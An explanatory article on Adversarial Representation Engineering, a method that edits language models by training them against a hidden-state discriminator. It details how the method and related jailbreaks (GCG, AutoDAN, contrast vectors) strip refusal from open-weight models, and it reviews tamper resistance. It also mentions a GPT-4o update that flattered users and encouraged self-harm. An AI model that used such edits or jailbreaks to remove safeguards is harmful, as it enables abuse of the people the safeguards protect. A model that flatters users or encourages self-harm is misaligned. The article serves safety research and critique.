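# Adversarial Representation Engineering: editing a language model's concepts with a trained discriminator

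## Reading and editing concepts inside language models before 2024

Adversarial Representation Engineering (ARE) changes how a language model behaves by training it on its own internal states. ARE trains a small classifier to recognise a concept in those states, such as refusal or truthfulness, and then trains the model until the classifier detects the concept everywhere. Yihao Zhang, Zeming Wei, Jun Sun and Meng Sun, of Peking University and Singapore Management University, published the method in 2024.

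Zhang, Wei and colleagues presented the method in April 2024 in *Towards General Conceptual Model Editing via Adversarial Representation Engineering*. They retitled the paper *Adversarial Representation Engineering: A General Model Editing Framework for Large Language Models* for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference held that December. They also changed their term for the small classifier from "sensor" in the first abstract to "discriminator" in the conference abstract.

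Most of the techniques in "Adversarial Representation Engineering" predate the paper. Editing a model through its internal states comes from 2023 work, the compute-efficient form of fine-tuning from 2021, and training two networks against each other from 2014.

### Hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state, or representation. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta often used in this research, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state after the final layer.

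The model learns to produce these numbers during training, which adjusts it until it predicts text well. Good prediction requires some record of things like tone, because an angry letter and a friendly one continue differently. Later layers can use this difference easily if angry passages sit in one region of the space and friendly ones in another. This plausibly explains why concepts separate, and there is decent evidence that many of them do. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA-2-Chat-13B more than 1,200 short scenarios, each meant to evoke one of six emotions without naming it. When they plotted the hidden states, clusters for the six emotions formed gradually from layer to layer. Such plots flatten thousands of dimensions onto a page and can make clusters look tidier than they are, so a second result from the same paper is stronger evidence. Zou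 and colleagues used 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to find a single direction in the hidden states of another model, Vicuna-13B, that separated new instructions into the same two groups with over 90% accuracy.

ARE relies on this kind of separation. Zhang and colleagues write that opposite concepts are "often distinctly separated" in the space, so that a simple classifier can tell them apart. They do not claim this for every concept. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. They describe the idea that each concept has its own straight-line direction as an assumption of the early work. Some concepts may have a more tangled shape.

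Reading a concept accurately also doesn't guarantee control over it. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for "utility", meaning how pleasant a situation is. Logistic regression, a standard way of training a classifier, gave the direction that predicted utility most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing that direction had little or no effect on the model's behaviour. The classifier had found a direction that correlates with utility but that the model apparently didn't use. This result is awkward for any method that uses a classifier to steer a model, including ARE.

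### The contrast vector

Zou and colleagues called their programme representation engineering, or RepE. It focuses on the overall pattern of activity in a layer, whereas other interpretability researchers try to trace individual neurons and the connections between them. RepE's reading half locates a concept in the hidden states, and its control half changes the hidden states to change the output.

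The simplest control tool is a reading vector. To find one, the researcher collects hidden states from a set of examples (5 to 128 are typically enough), takes differences between pairs of them, and extracts the main direction along which the differences vary. Adding this vector to the model's hidden states strengthens the concept. The method's weakness is that it adds the same vector for every input.

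A contrast vector is specific to the input. To make a model more truthful, Zou and colleagues ran each question with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and again with "Give an untruthful answer". Subtracting one hidden state from the other gives the contrast vector v, and the edit adds a scaled copy of v to the hidden state h of the ordinary run:

v = h(truthful) − h(untruthful)

h′ = h + αv

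The coefficient α sets the strength. All of this happens during inference, while the model is producing its answer, and the model's weights don't change.

A made-up example with two dimensions instead of 4,096 shows the arithmetic. Suppose the truthful instruction gives the hidden state (3, 1) and the untruthful one gives (1, 2), so their difference v is (2, −1). Suppose the plain question gives (1.5, 2). With α = 0.25, the edit adds (0.5, −0.25), and the new state is (2, 1.75). Multiplying a state by v, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results gives a score for how far the state lies in the direction of v. The untruthful state scores 0 and the truthful one 5, while the plain state scores 1 before the edit and 2.25 after it. With α = 1, the new state would be (3.5, 1), which scores 6. This is higher than the truthful state's score, and it is hard to predict how a model will behave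 with a state that far along v.

In practice, the edit applies to several layers. Changing an early layer alters every later one, so Zou and colleagues edited the earliest layer first and recomputed the contrast vector for each later layer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model from 31.0% to 47.9%, and that of the 13-billion-parameter model from 35.9% to 54.0%. With reading vectors, accuracy reached only 34.1% and 42.4%. The contrast-vector method took more than three times the computation per answer, since the model has to process each input under both instructions and again with neither.

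### Three complaints, checked against the RepE paper

Zhang and colleagues give three main reasons for wanting a better method than adding vectors: it could damage the model's general performance, the vector may overfit, and the results might depend heavily on hyperparameters, the settings a researcher picks by hand. They also worry that the output becomes less natural and varied. They hedge each of these concerns with "could", "may" or "might", so the findings of the RepE experiments are worth checking.

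Zou and colleagues tested the contrast vector only on TruthfulQA, so the RepE paper doesn't show whether it harms general performance. Their other edits did have side effects. Subtracting a "memorisation" vector made a model recite famous quotations much less often, while its accuracy on the dates of historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%. Adding a "harmfulness" vector to Vicuna-13B had a larger side effect. The share of harmless instructions it followed fell from 94% to 86%, because it became too ready to refuse. With a gentler edit, which amplified whatever judgement of harmfulness the model had already formed, the share was 88%. Reviewing the wider literature, Wehner and colleagues conclude that RepE methods tend not to degrade a model's abilities strongly, though they still list preserving performance as an open problem. The complaint looks like a fair worry, but it is too harsh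 as a general description of RepE.

The charge of overfitting fits reading vectors much better than contrast vectors. A reading vector comes from a small sample and can pick up accidental features of that sample. In their main text, Zou and colleagues deny that this happened with truthfulness, and point out that directions from three different sources of examples performed about equally well (55.0%, 58.9% and 58.2% on TruthfulQA for the 7-billion model). In their appendix, however, they warn that a small fraction of runs on standard question-answering tests may do much worse than average when the random examples happen to share some superficial feature. A contrast vector has no training sample to overfit, but the subtraction keeps everything that differs between the two instructions, including any associations the word "untruthful" has besides untruthfulness.

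Zou and colleagues chose the contrast vector's hyperparameters using a small set of model-written examples. They edited every third layer, starting at layer 8 in the smaller model and layer 10 in the larger, with α = 0.25 in both. Elsewhere they mention avoiding the later layers of the 7-billion-parameter model because of "instability". Using the same α for both model sizes is mild evidence that the method is not extremely sensitive to its settings, but they report no scores for the contrast vector at other settings, so its sensitivity remains unclear. ARE also needs hand-picked settings, including which layers to read, which to edit and how long to train.

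### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Instead of pushing the hidden states at every answer, one can train the change into the weights once. Ordinary fine-tuning does this by continuing a model's training on new data, which updates billions of numbers. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, B and A at rank 8 (eight columns and eight rows respectively) hold 65,536 in total. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, BA can be merged into W, and the edited model then runs as fast as the original. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of trained parameters by a factor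 of up to 10,000 and training memory by a factor of three.

RepE already had a tool of this kind. Zou and colleagues trained LoRA matrices to bring the model's hidden states near where a contrast vector would have pushed them, without any help at inference. Training took 40 to 80 steps. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 42.3% accuracy on TruthfulQA, somewhat below the contrast vector's 47.9%, but with almost no extra computation per answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that RepE "did not provide a practical solution to edit the model". ARE differs in its target. The RepE version trains hidden states toward points computed from the original, frozen model, while ARE trains them toward whatever its discriminator classifies as showing the concept, and the discriminator keeps learning.

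### Generative adversarial networks

That moving target comes from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into a sample, such as a picture of a handwritten digit. The discriminator D takes a sample x and estimates the probability that it came from the real data. They compare the networks to counterfeiters and police, who each improve because the other does. D is trained to increase, and G to decrease, the average of log D(x) over real samples plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated ones. Training alternates between one or more updates to D and one update to G. In theory, given enough capacity and training, the generated samples match the real data's distribution and D can do no better than output ½ every time. Goodfellow and colleagues warn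 that if G trains too long without updates to D, it can collapse into producing nearly the same sample over and over. In ARE, the language model takes the generator's place, and hidden states replace the pictures.

### Refusal and jailbreaks

Refusal is one of the two concepts on which Zhang and colleagues tested ARE most fully. A model trained only to predict text will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore add safety training, often by having people compare answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer, until it declines harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt or an edit to the model that gets it to comply anyway. People write some jailbreak prompts by hand, while search programs find others that look like nonsense.

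Zou and colleagues found that Vicuna-13B refused 99% of harmful instructions when they were given plainly, 65% with a handwritten jailbreak attached, and 16% with a machine-generated one. Yet the harmfulness direction in its hidden states still separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy, so the jailbreaks had disrupted a step between representing harm and refusing. They also found that pushing the hidden states of LLaMA-2-Chat-13B towards happiness raised its compliance with 500 harmful instructions from 0% to 100%, while pushing them towards sadness left it at 0%.

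Research published in 2023 showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can also undo much of a model's safety training, sometimes unintentionally. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and edit, and LoRA had made fine-tuning them affordable for many more people. An edit to downloaded weights stays in every copy of the edited model, and the original developer cannot reverse it. A jailbreak prompt, by contrast, affects only the conversation in which it is used, and a company that runs the model can try to filter it out.

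## How ARE trains a model and a discriminator in turns

Zhang and colleagues explain ARE with the concept "angry". The aim is a model that answers every prompt angrily. Anger is a good first example because it is easy to recognise.

### Defining the goal

The paper defines a concept as a property of responses. Each concept c, such as "angry", has a judge function J_c, which returns 1 if a human expert judges that a sentence shows the concept and 0 otherwise. Each concept also has an opposite, whose judge function is 1 − J_c. Making a model less angry is therefore the same kind of task as making it more angry, and one method can do both.

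Let M_θ(x) be the response that a model with weights θ gives to the prompt x. The ideal edit would solve this problem:

maximise over θ: E_x[ J_c(M_θ(x)) ]

E_x stands for the average over all prompts the model might receive. The edit should make the share of angry responses as high as possible.

Nobody can compute this average, because the full range of future prompts is unknown and a human expert can't judge every response during training. J_c is also always either 0 or 1, while gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, needs a score that changes slightly when the weights change slightly.

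Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the ideal problem with one they can solve. They start with a small, varied set of prompts that don't normally bring out the concept. These are the anti-target inputs, I_A (the paper's word is "antithetical"). The goal becomes an angry response to each of them:

maximise over θ: the sum of J_c(M_θ(x)) over all x in I_A

This still needs the judge. So they add a set of target inputs, I_T, to which the unedited model already tends to respond angrily. Ideally every response to a target input would be angry, but the formal requirement is only that anger is more common there:

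(average of J_c over responses to I_A) < (average of J_c over responses to I_T)

Suppose 5 of 100 responses to the anti-target inputs are angry, and 90 of 100 responses to the target inputs are angry. The condition holds, since 0.05 < 0.90. It would also hold if only 6 of the target responses were angry, but a classifier could then learn almost nothing from the two sets.

With both sets in hand, the model can supply its own examples of anger, and the task is to make it treat anti-target inputs the way it already treats target inputs. Matching the responses word by word would be too strict, because there are many ways to be angry. Zhang and colleagues match hidden states instead:

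minimise over θ: L(R_T, R_A)

R_T and R_A are the representations of the two sets of inputs, and L measures how different they are. The discriminator will supply L.

The last replacement changes the problem more than the notation suggests, because J_c applies to a response, whereas R_T and R_A come from the model's processing of the prompt, before it generates any of its reply. ARE therefore never checks during training whether a response is angry. It assumes that the model's state at the end of the prompt will set the tone of the response. This assumption is reasonable because the model starts its reply from that state, but only tests on text the model generates after training can confirm it.

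### Making the two sets of prompts

For anger, the researcher collects neutral prompts as the anti-target inputs, then adds "respond in an angry manner" to each one to get the target inputs. Zhang and colleagues also describe an automatic method, in which a model such as ChatGPT 3.5 writes sentences "that one might respond to" in the desired manner. They say that about 100 prompts per set are enough, though their truthfulness experiment used 250.

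With either recipe, the discriminator could learn to detect something other than anger. In the first, every target input contains the same few extra words, so the discriminator could detect the instruction instead. That might be harmless here, because a model that treats every prompt as if it ended with this instruction would presumably sound angry. The second recipe is riskier because sentences that provoke anger may also be shorter, ruder or about different subjects, and the discriminator could pick up any of these differences. Zhang and colleagues list dependence on such hand-made or AI-made datasets as one of ARE's two major limitations, along with misuse.

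### The discriminator

The discriminator is a two-layer network with 512 hidden units. It takes the last token's hidden states from several of the language model's layers, which the researcher can join end to end, and returns the probability that they show the concept. The last token is the natural choice because, in this kind of model, each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole prompt.

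The first and final versions of the paper give different layers for the discriminator to read. The first version lists layers −18 to −23, counted from the end, which are layers 10 to 15 in the 32-layer Llama-2-7B. An appendix in the final version lists the last five layers, 28 to 32. A change to layer 20 cannot affect the hidden states at layer 15, so if the discriminator reads only layers 10 to 15, training can alter only the layers up to 15. Anyone trying to reproduce ARE should check the released code.

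The discriminator is large for its task, whichever layers it reads. Its input is five hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, or 20,480 numbers in total, and connecting these to 512 units takes about 10.5 million weights. It may be trained on as few as 200 prompts. With 20,480 input dimensions, even a linear classifier can separate 200 points perfectly under almost any labelling, including a random one. High accuracy on the training prompts is therefore very weak evidence that the discriminator has learned to recognise anger.

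### One epoch of training

ARE starts each epoch, or round of training, by running the current model on all the prompts and recording their representations, each labeled "target" or "anti-target".

The discriminator D then trains on these labels. Let D(r) be the probability it gives that representation r shows the concept. Its loss, the number that training reduces, is the average over all the representations of

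−log D(r) if r comes from a target input

−log(1 − D(r)) if r comes from an anti-target input

This is the usual cross-entropy loss for classifiers. It is close to zero when D gives the correct label a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Next, ARE freezes the discriminator and trains the language model, which plays the part of the generator G. Here G(x) is not a piece of text but the representation of prompt x. The two networks are joined into one, with a prompt going in and a probability coming out, so the training signal can pass back through the frozen discriminator to the model. The generator's loss is the average over all prompts, from both sets, of

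−log D(G(x))

Every prompt now counts as if its correct label were "target". Training changes only the LoRA matrices, the small additions to the model's frozen weights, in selected layers. Since the edited model produces new representations, the next epoch starts by collecting them afresh. (The paper's pseudocode garbles both losses, and taken literally it requires the logarithm of zero. The formulas above follow the paper's main text.)

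The whole process takes little time. In the refusal experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for 50 epochs in about 30 minutes. Two models with weaker safety training, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, needed 3 epochs and about 3 minutes.

A made-up case with one prompt of each kind shows how the losses move. The logarithms are natural ones.

| Stage | D on target input | D on anti-target input | Discriminator's loss | Generator's loss |
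|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training D | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.164 | 0.857 |
| After training G | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.204 | 0.105 |
| Representations indistinguishable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

In the first row, the discriminator's loss is the average of −log 0.9 (0.105) and −log 0.8 (0.223). The generator's loss is the average of −log 0.9 (0.105) and −log 0.2 (1.609). Nearly all of the generator's loss comes from the anti-target input, so training mostly changes how the model represents neutral prompts.

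The second row shows what happens if the LoRA update succeeds completely against the frozen discriminator. The generator's loss is now low, and the discriminator's loss is high because the discriminator confidently mislabels the neutral prompt. The discriminator then trains again and learns to detect whatever difference remains, which raises the generator's loss again.

In the last row, the discriminator has no difference left to detect. With two sets of equal size, its best output is always 0.5, which gives both networks a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The generator's loss is much higher here than in the second row, although the edit has gone further. A low generator loss partway through training may just mean that the discriminator is out of date.

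### Why the discriminator has to keep learning

Zhang and colleagues write that a discriminator trained only once, before the model is trained against it, may fit "non-robust features" and prove unreliable for fine-tuning. The term comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which uses it for patterns that predict the right label well but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Such patterns are real regularities in the data. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set of slightly altered examples, each labeled with the wrong answer that the alteration had caused a classifier to give. A network trained on that set still did well on ordinary data, as *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) recounts.

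ARE can fail if the discriminator relies on a side effect of the added instruction instead of the target concept. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state tracks anger and the second tracks such a side effect. Target inputs give (1, 1) and anti-target inputs give (0, 0), so a discriminator that uses only the second coordinate classifies every example correctly. Training the model against this discriminator can move neutral prompts to (0, 1), which leaves its replies as calm as before. The retrained discriminator must then separate (1, 1) from (0, 1), which differ only in the anger coordinate, so in this toy case the second round pushes the model towards anger.

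*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* also describes a different kind of weakness, "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of trained weights and don't depend on any useful pattern in the data. Retraining should help with these too, because the states that exploit a blind spot are added to the next round's training data with their true labels.

Zhang and colleagues also conjecture that a single fixed objective rewards a few highly effective patterns, which leads an edited model to repeat itself, and that a changing discriminator avoids this. These arguments for retraining are plausible, but they report no experiment that compares a retrained discriminator with a fixed one. Their comparisons are with other editing methods, which differ from ARE in many ways at once. The central design choice therefore rests mostly on reasoning, and it isn't clear how much retraining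 contributes to ARE's performance.

### Two departures from an ordinary adversarial network

ARE borrows its alternating updates from generative adversarial networks (GANs), and it uses a form of generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended in practice. In their original objective, the generator minimises log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sample is real. This gives a very weak training signal when the discriminator easily rejects the generator's samples. Maximising log D, the form they recommended, gives a strong one. When D is 0.01, for example, its gradient is 99 times larger.

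The larger difference is that a GAN's generator has to match a fixed collection of real data, while ARE has no outside data to match. The same language model produces both the target and the anti-target representations, and every update can change both. The theoretical result that a GAN's samples end up matching the real data therefore doesn't carry over to ARE.

This also removes a safeguard that GANs have. If a GAN's generator keeps producing the same picture, a well-trained discriminator can detect this because the real pictures vary. But if ARE's updates gave every prompt in both sets the same hidden state at the layers the discriminator reads, the discriminator would output 0.5 for all of them. Training would appear to have succeeded, even though the model could no longer distinguish a question about eggs from one about tax.

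The generator's loss doesn't rule this out. It depends only on the discriminator's output, and has no term that rewards fluent text or correct answers, or that penalises changes to unrelated behaviour. A researcher could add one, such as a penalty when the edited model's predictions on ordinary text drift from the original's. As it stands, the method protects other behaviour only indirectly, by freezing the original weights, using LoRA to limit the changes made to them, and keeping training short. These measures may well be enough in practice, but the abstract's claim of editing without "compromising baseline performance" needs testing, because the method doesn't guarantee it.

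### When to stop

Zhang and colleagues say that training can stop early once the discriminator can no longer separate the two sets of representations and its loss levels off. To illustrate training, they plot 256 prompts, half normal and half malicious, from a refusal experiment that aimed to make the model treat both kinds alike. Before training, the prompts form two distinct clusters. After one epoch the malicious prompts have started moving towards the normal ones, and after 30 epochs the two clusters have nearly merged, with remaining differences that Zhang and colleagues call negligible.

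The plot alone can't support that conclusion. It was made with t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a page and is designed to keep close neighbours together, but doesn't preserve the size of the gaps between groups. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that strongly separated data and almost unseparated data can produce identical clustered plots. The clear gap before training therefore doesn't show how far apart the two groups were.

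The merged clusters are also hard to interpret. Theorists have proved that t-SNE will display clusters that are round and far enough apart, so a merged plot is some evidence against a large, simple separation. But Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found that real data often violate the conditions of such proofs, and gave examples where t-SNE hides clear clusters even after careful tuning. Bergam and colleagues made two clusters, totaling 400 points, disappear from a plot by adding one point between them.

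A direct test would measure how well a classifier can still separate the representations. The discriminator's own loss measures this, but it can also be misleading. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets and to defeat an adversary that was learning to recover the author's race from the network's hidden states. The race labels were themselves estimates, based on wording and location. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, about the level of guessing, but a new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished network's states, reached 56.0%. Without the adversarial training the figure was 64.5%, so the method had removed only some of the information. Restarting the adversary from scratch every few epochs did not improve the result.

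*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that existing methods for removing a concept from representations remain vulnerable to nonlinear classifiers, and proposes a method designed to withstand them. ARE's discriminator is nonlinear, but so was Elazar and Goldberg's adversary. A loss of 0.693 could mean that the two sets have merged, or only that this discriminator can no longer separate them. Training a fresh discriminator on new prompts after the last epoch would help to distinguish these cases, and would take little time. The edit can still work if some difference remains, because ARE aims to change behaviour. A model may reply angrily to every prompt even if its hidden states still differ between prompts that include a request for anger and prompts that don't.

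## Strengthening and removing refusal: the 2024 results and the risk of misuse

Refusals are easier to count than angry answers, so they make a good test of ARE. Zhang and colleagues used it to both strengthen and weaken refusal in three open-weight models from 2023 (Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B). They trained on normal and malicious prompts from the RepE project, then tested on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests that jailbreak researchers published in 2023. They don't mention checking whether the training and test prompts overlap. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the results show what the method could do to small models of that time.

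### Strengthening refusal

Without any editing, Llama-2 refused every plainly worded AdvBench request and Vicuna refused 95.0%, which left little room for improvement. The informative test was against two automated jailbreaks. GCG searches for a string of characters, often gibberish, that makes the model comply when it is added to a request. AutoDAN searches for jailbreak prompts that read like ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues compared ARE with two defences that only add text to the prompt. Self-Reminder tells the model to behave responsibly, and In-Context Defense shows it an example of a refusal. These were the refusal rates, in per cent:

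| Model | Defence | No attack | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 100.0 | 70.0 | 51.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Self-Reminder | 100.0 | 85.6 | 60.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | In-Context Defense | 100.0 | 92.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ARE | 100.0 | 99.0 | 89.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | None | 95.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | Self-Reminder | 99.3 | 12.3 | 12.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | In-Context Defense | 99.7 | 4.0 | 18.4 |
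| Vicuna-7B | ARE | 100.0 | 44.3 | 32.3 |

(Guanaco is missing, although Zhang and colleagues list it for both the attack and the defence experiments.)

The edit worked well on Llama-2, where AutoDAN's success rate fell from 30.0% to 1.0% and GCG's from 48.7% to 10.3%. On Vicuna, AutoDAN's rate fell from 96.8% to 55.7% and GCG's from 96.5% to 67.7%, so both attacks still succeeded more than half the time. Zhang and colleagues write that success rates on Vicuna "markedly decreased to 41.1% for AutoDAN and 28.8% for GCG", but those numbers are the sizes of the falls in percentage points. The error appears in both versions of the paper and makes the edit look more effective than it was according to the paper's own table.

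Training time may explain part of the gap between the models. Zhang and colleagues trained Vicuna for far fewer epochs than Llama-2. That makes sense for removing refusal, but a model that refuses weakly presumably needs more training to strengthen its refusals, and they don't give separate settings for the defence.

The results also have no error bars. With 500 prompts, chance could move a figure like 32.3% by about four percentage points either way, so ARE's lead over the other two defences is too large to be due to chance.

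It is less clear whether the attacks were a fair test of the edited models. GCG and AutoDAN both fit their prompts to one particular model, so any change to the weights can make an existing prompt fail, even if a fresh search against the new model would succeed just as easily. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they reran the searches on the edited models or reused earlier prompts. If they reused them, the table shows only that old attacks stop working, not that the edited models resist an attacker who adapts.

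A model that refused everything would score 100% in every column. This is a concern for ARE, because training that pushes every prompt towards refusal will push harmless ones too. RepE's cruder "harmfulness" vector had a similar side effect on Vicuna-13B. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues say they aim to keep the model useful on normal prompts, but neither version reports how often the strengthened models refuse harmless requests. Without that figure, it is hard to know how much of the gain a developer could use.

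The choice of baselines also favors ARE somewhat, since a method that retrains the model should beat a sentence or two added to the prompt. Zou, Phan and colleagues presented a more comparable method at the same conference, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Short Circuiting*. It interrupts the representations that lead to harmful output as the model responds. They report that it withstands powerful attacks the model did not see in training, without making the model less useful. Zhang and colleagues don't compare ARE with it.

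### Removing refusal

For the opposite edit, removing refusal, Zhang and colleagues compared ARE with seven existing attacks. Four work through the prompt: GCG, AutoDAN, In-Context Attack (which shows the model an example of compliance) and DeepInception (which wraps the request in fiction). The other three change the model or its hidden states: RepE's contrast vector and two forms of fine-tuning on harmful examples, Shadow Alignment and HEDA. A lower refusal rate here means a more successful attack.

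| Attack | Guanaco-7B | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepInception | 54.3 | 58.5 | 99.3 |
| In-Context Attack | 29.8 | 35.3 | 94.6 |
| AutoDAN | 2.1 | 3.2 | 70.0 |
| GCG | 1.9 | 3.5 | 51.3 |
| Shadow Alignment | 7.0 | 8.9 | 23.5 |
| HEDA | 2.9 | 4.6 | 20.0 |
| Contrast vector | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| ARE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

ARE removed refusal almost completely. On Llama-2, the refusal rate fell to 0.5%, or two or three of 500 prompts. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues describe this as a cut "from 20% to less than 1%" compared with existing fine-tuning methods. That is accurate for HEDA but leaves out the contrast vector, which isn't a fine-tuning method and had already reached 5.9%. ARE's lead over the best earlier method is therefore 5.4 percentage points on Llama-2 and about one point on the other two models. ARE still has the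 practical advantage that its edit stays in the weights.

An appendix extends the comparison to Llama-2-13B-Chat, Llama-2-70B-Chat and Vicuna-13B. It reports refusal rates of 20.0%, 4.6% and 2.9% for the contrast vector, and 0.5%, 0.0% and 0.0% for ARE. All six numbers also appear in the table for the 7-billion-parameter models, where the first three are listed under HEDA. This is almost certainly a copying error, since different models would hardly produce the same six figures. Unless Zhang and colleagues publish corrected figures, their refusal results cover only the 7-billion-parameter models.

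The 0.5% and the defence table's 99.0% come from different kinds of test, so they don't show that ARE works equally well in both directions. Zhang and colleagues tested removal on plain requests, with nobody trying to restore the refusals, but they tested strengthening against programs that search for a way around the refusals. The second task is much harder, and the Vicuna results suggest that ARE is considerably better at removing refusals than at strengthening them.

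### What a refusal rate leaves out

Zhang and colleagues define attack success as 100% minus the refusal rate, so any reply that isn't a refusal counts as a successful attack, even if it is useless because it is vague, wrong, off the subject or incoherent. They don't say how they identified refusals, and the choice of method matters. *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal*, a study of how models encode refusal, first searched replies for keywords, found this unreliable, and ended up using manual review of every reply.

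Later work measures more than refusal. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) scored replies with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that rates from 0 to 1 how compliant, specific and convincing each reply is. A high score can still mislead, because the model may have lost much of the ability that would make its answers useful. When they tuned an attack on Qwen3-8B only to raise the harmfulness score, the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. They therefore counted only attacks that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro accuracy by no more than a tenth.

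Low scores need the same caution, because a model can seem safe when it is just bad at answering anything. Before any tampering, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B scored 0.64 for harmfulness and the base version scored 0.31. Hossain and colleagues read the outputs and attributed the difference mainly to the base model's poor grasp of instructions.

ARE's removal results show that the edited models stopped refusing, but they include no comparable check on whether the harmful answers were competent. They also don't establish how much practical help a malicious user would have got from a 7-billion-parameter model of 2023, which may well have been little.

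### The authors' case and the added risk

Zhang and colleagues present the removal of refusal as red-teaming, an attack meant to find weaknesses. They also argue that the editing works in both directions, so defenders can use it too. In the first version, they add that their results imply "we might need additional countermeasures" to protect open models from such editing. In the final version, they replace that sentence with an appendix on limitations, where they acknowledge that people could use the method to bypass safety mechanisms and produce hate speech or misinformation, and call for more work on prevention.

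Zhang and colleagues don't propose any measures to prevent misuse. On the NeurIPS checklist, they answered yes to the question of whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of high-risk models or data, on the grounds that their method can protect models from jailbreaks. That answer describes how a defender could use ARE, but it doesn't limit who can use the code, which they link to in the conference abstract.

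The two-way argument is much stronger for closed models than for open ones. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) note in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* that changing a model through its representations requires access to its internals. A company that keeps its weights private can strengthen refusal with ARE, and outsiders can't reverse the edit. If the company publishes the strengthened weights, anyone who downloads them can use ARE to remove refusal. Zhang and colleagues don't test whether a strengthened model resists this any better than an ordinary one.

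Even so, publishing ARE probably added little to the risk, because removing refusal was already easy. ARE is cheap to run and its code is public, but the same was true of the alternatives, and the contrast vector already left Llama-2 refusing only about one request in seventeen. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, which reported a comparable finding in 2024, made the same point about its own work, noting that people already knew cheap fine-tuning could remove safety training.

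This is less reassuring than it sounds, because it means the risk already existed. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

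A developer also can't take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do that for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs don't help much either, since anyone running the model can switch them off.

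### Whether open weights can resist tampering

The countermeasures that Zhang and colleagues asked for would have to be built into the model's weights and keep working after someone edits them. Researchers call this tamper resistance, and so far it is weak. Among recent reviews, the one by Casper and colleagues comes closest to an official view, because four of its 22 authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, but it is not a government assessment. Casper and colleagues find a large gap between what developers of defences report and what outside testers observe. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In outside tests, the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps (weight updates) of fine-tuning.

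A few hundred steps of fine-tuning is very little, since Casper and colleagues point out that even several thousand may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They think enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make tampering tedious and expensive. It isn't clear that any defence can make it expensive enough to deter people.

The broadest test so far supports this view, although it isn't fully independent, since Casper and one of his co-authors on the review also worked on it. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering, not including ARE, on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences built in. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 while preserving most of the model's ability. Undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

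TAR, which did best of the five defences, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score before any attack from about 45% to about 18%. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. The short-circuiting defence from 2024, also among the five, didn't prevent successful tampering either.

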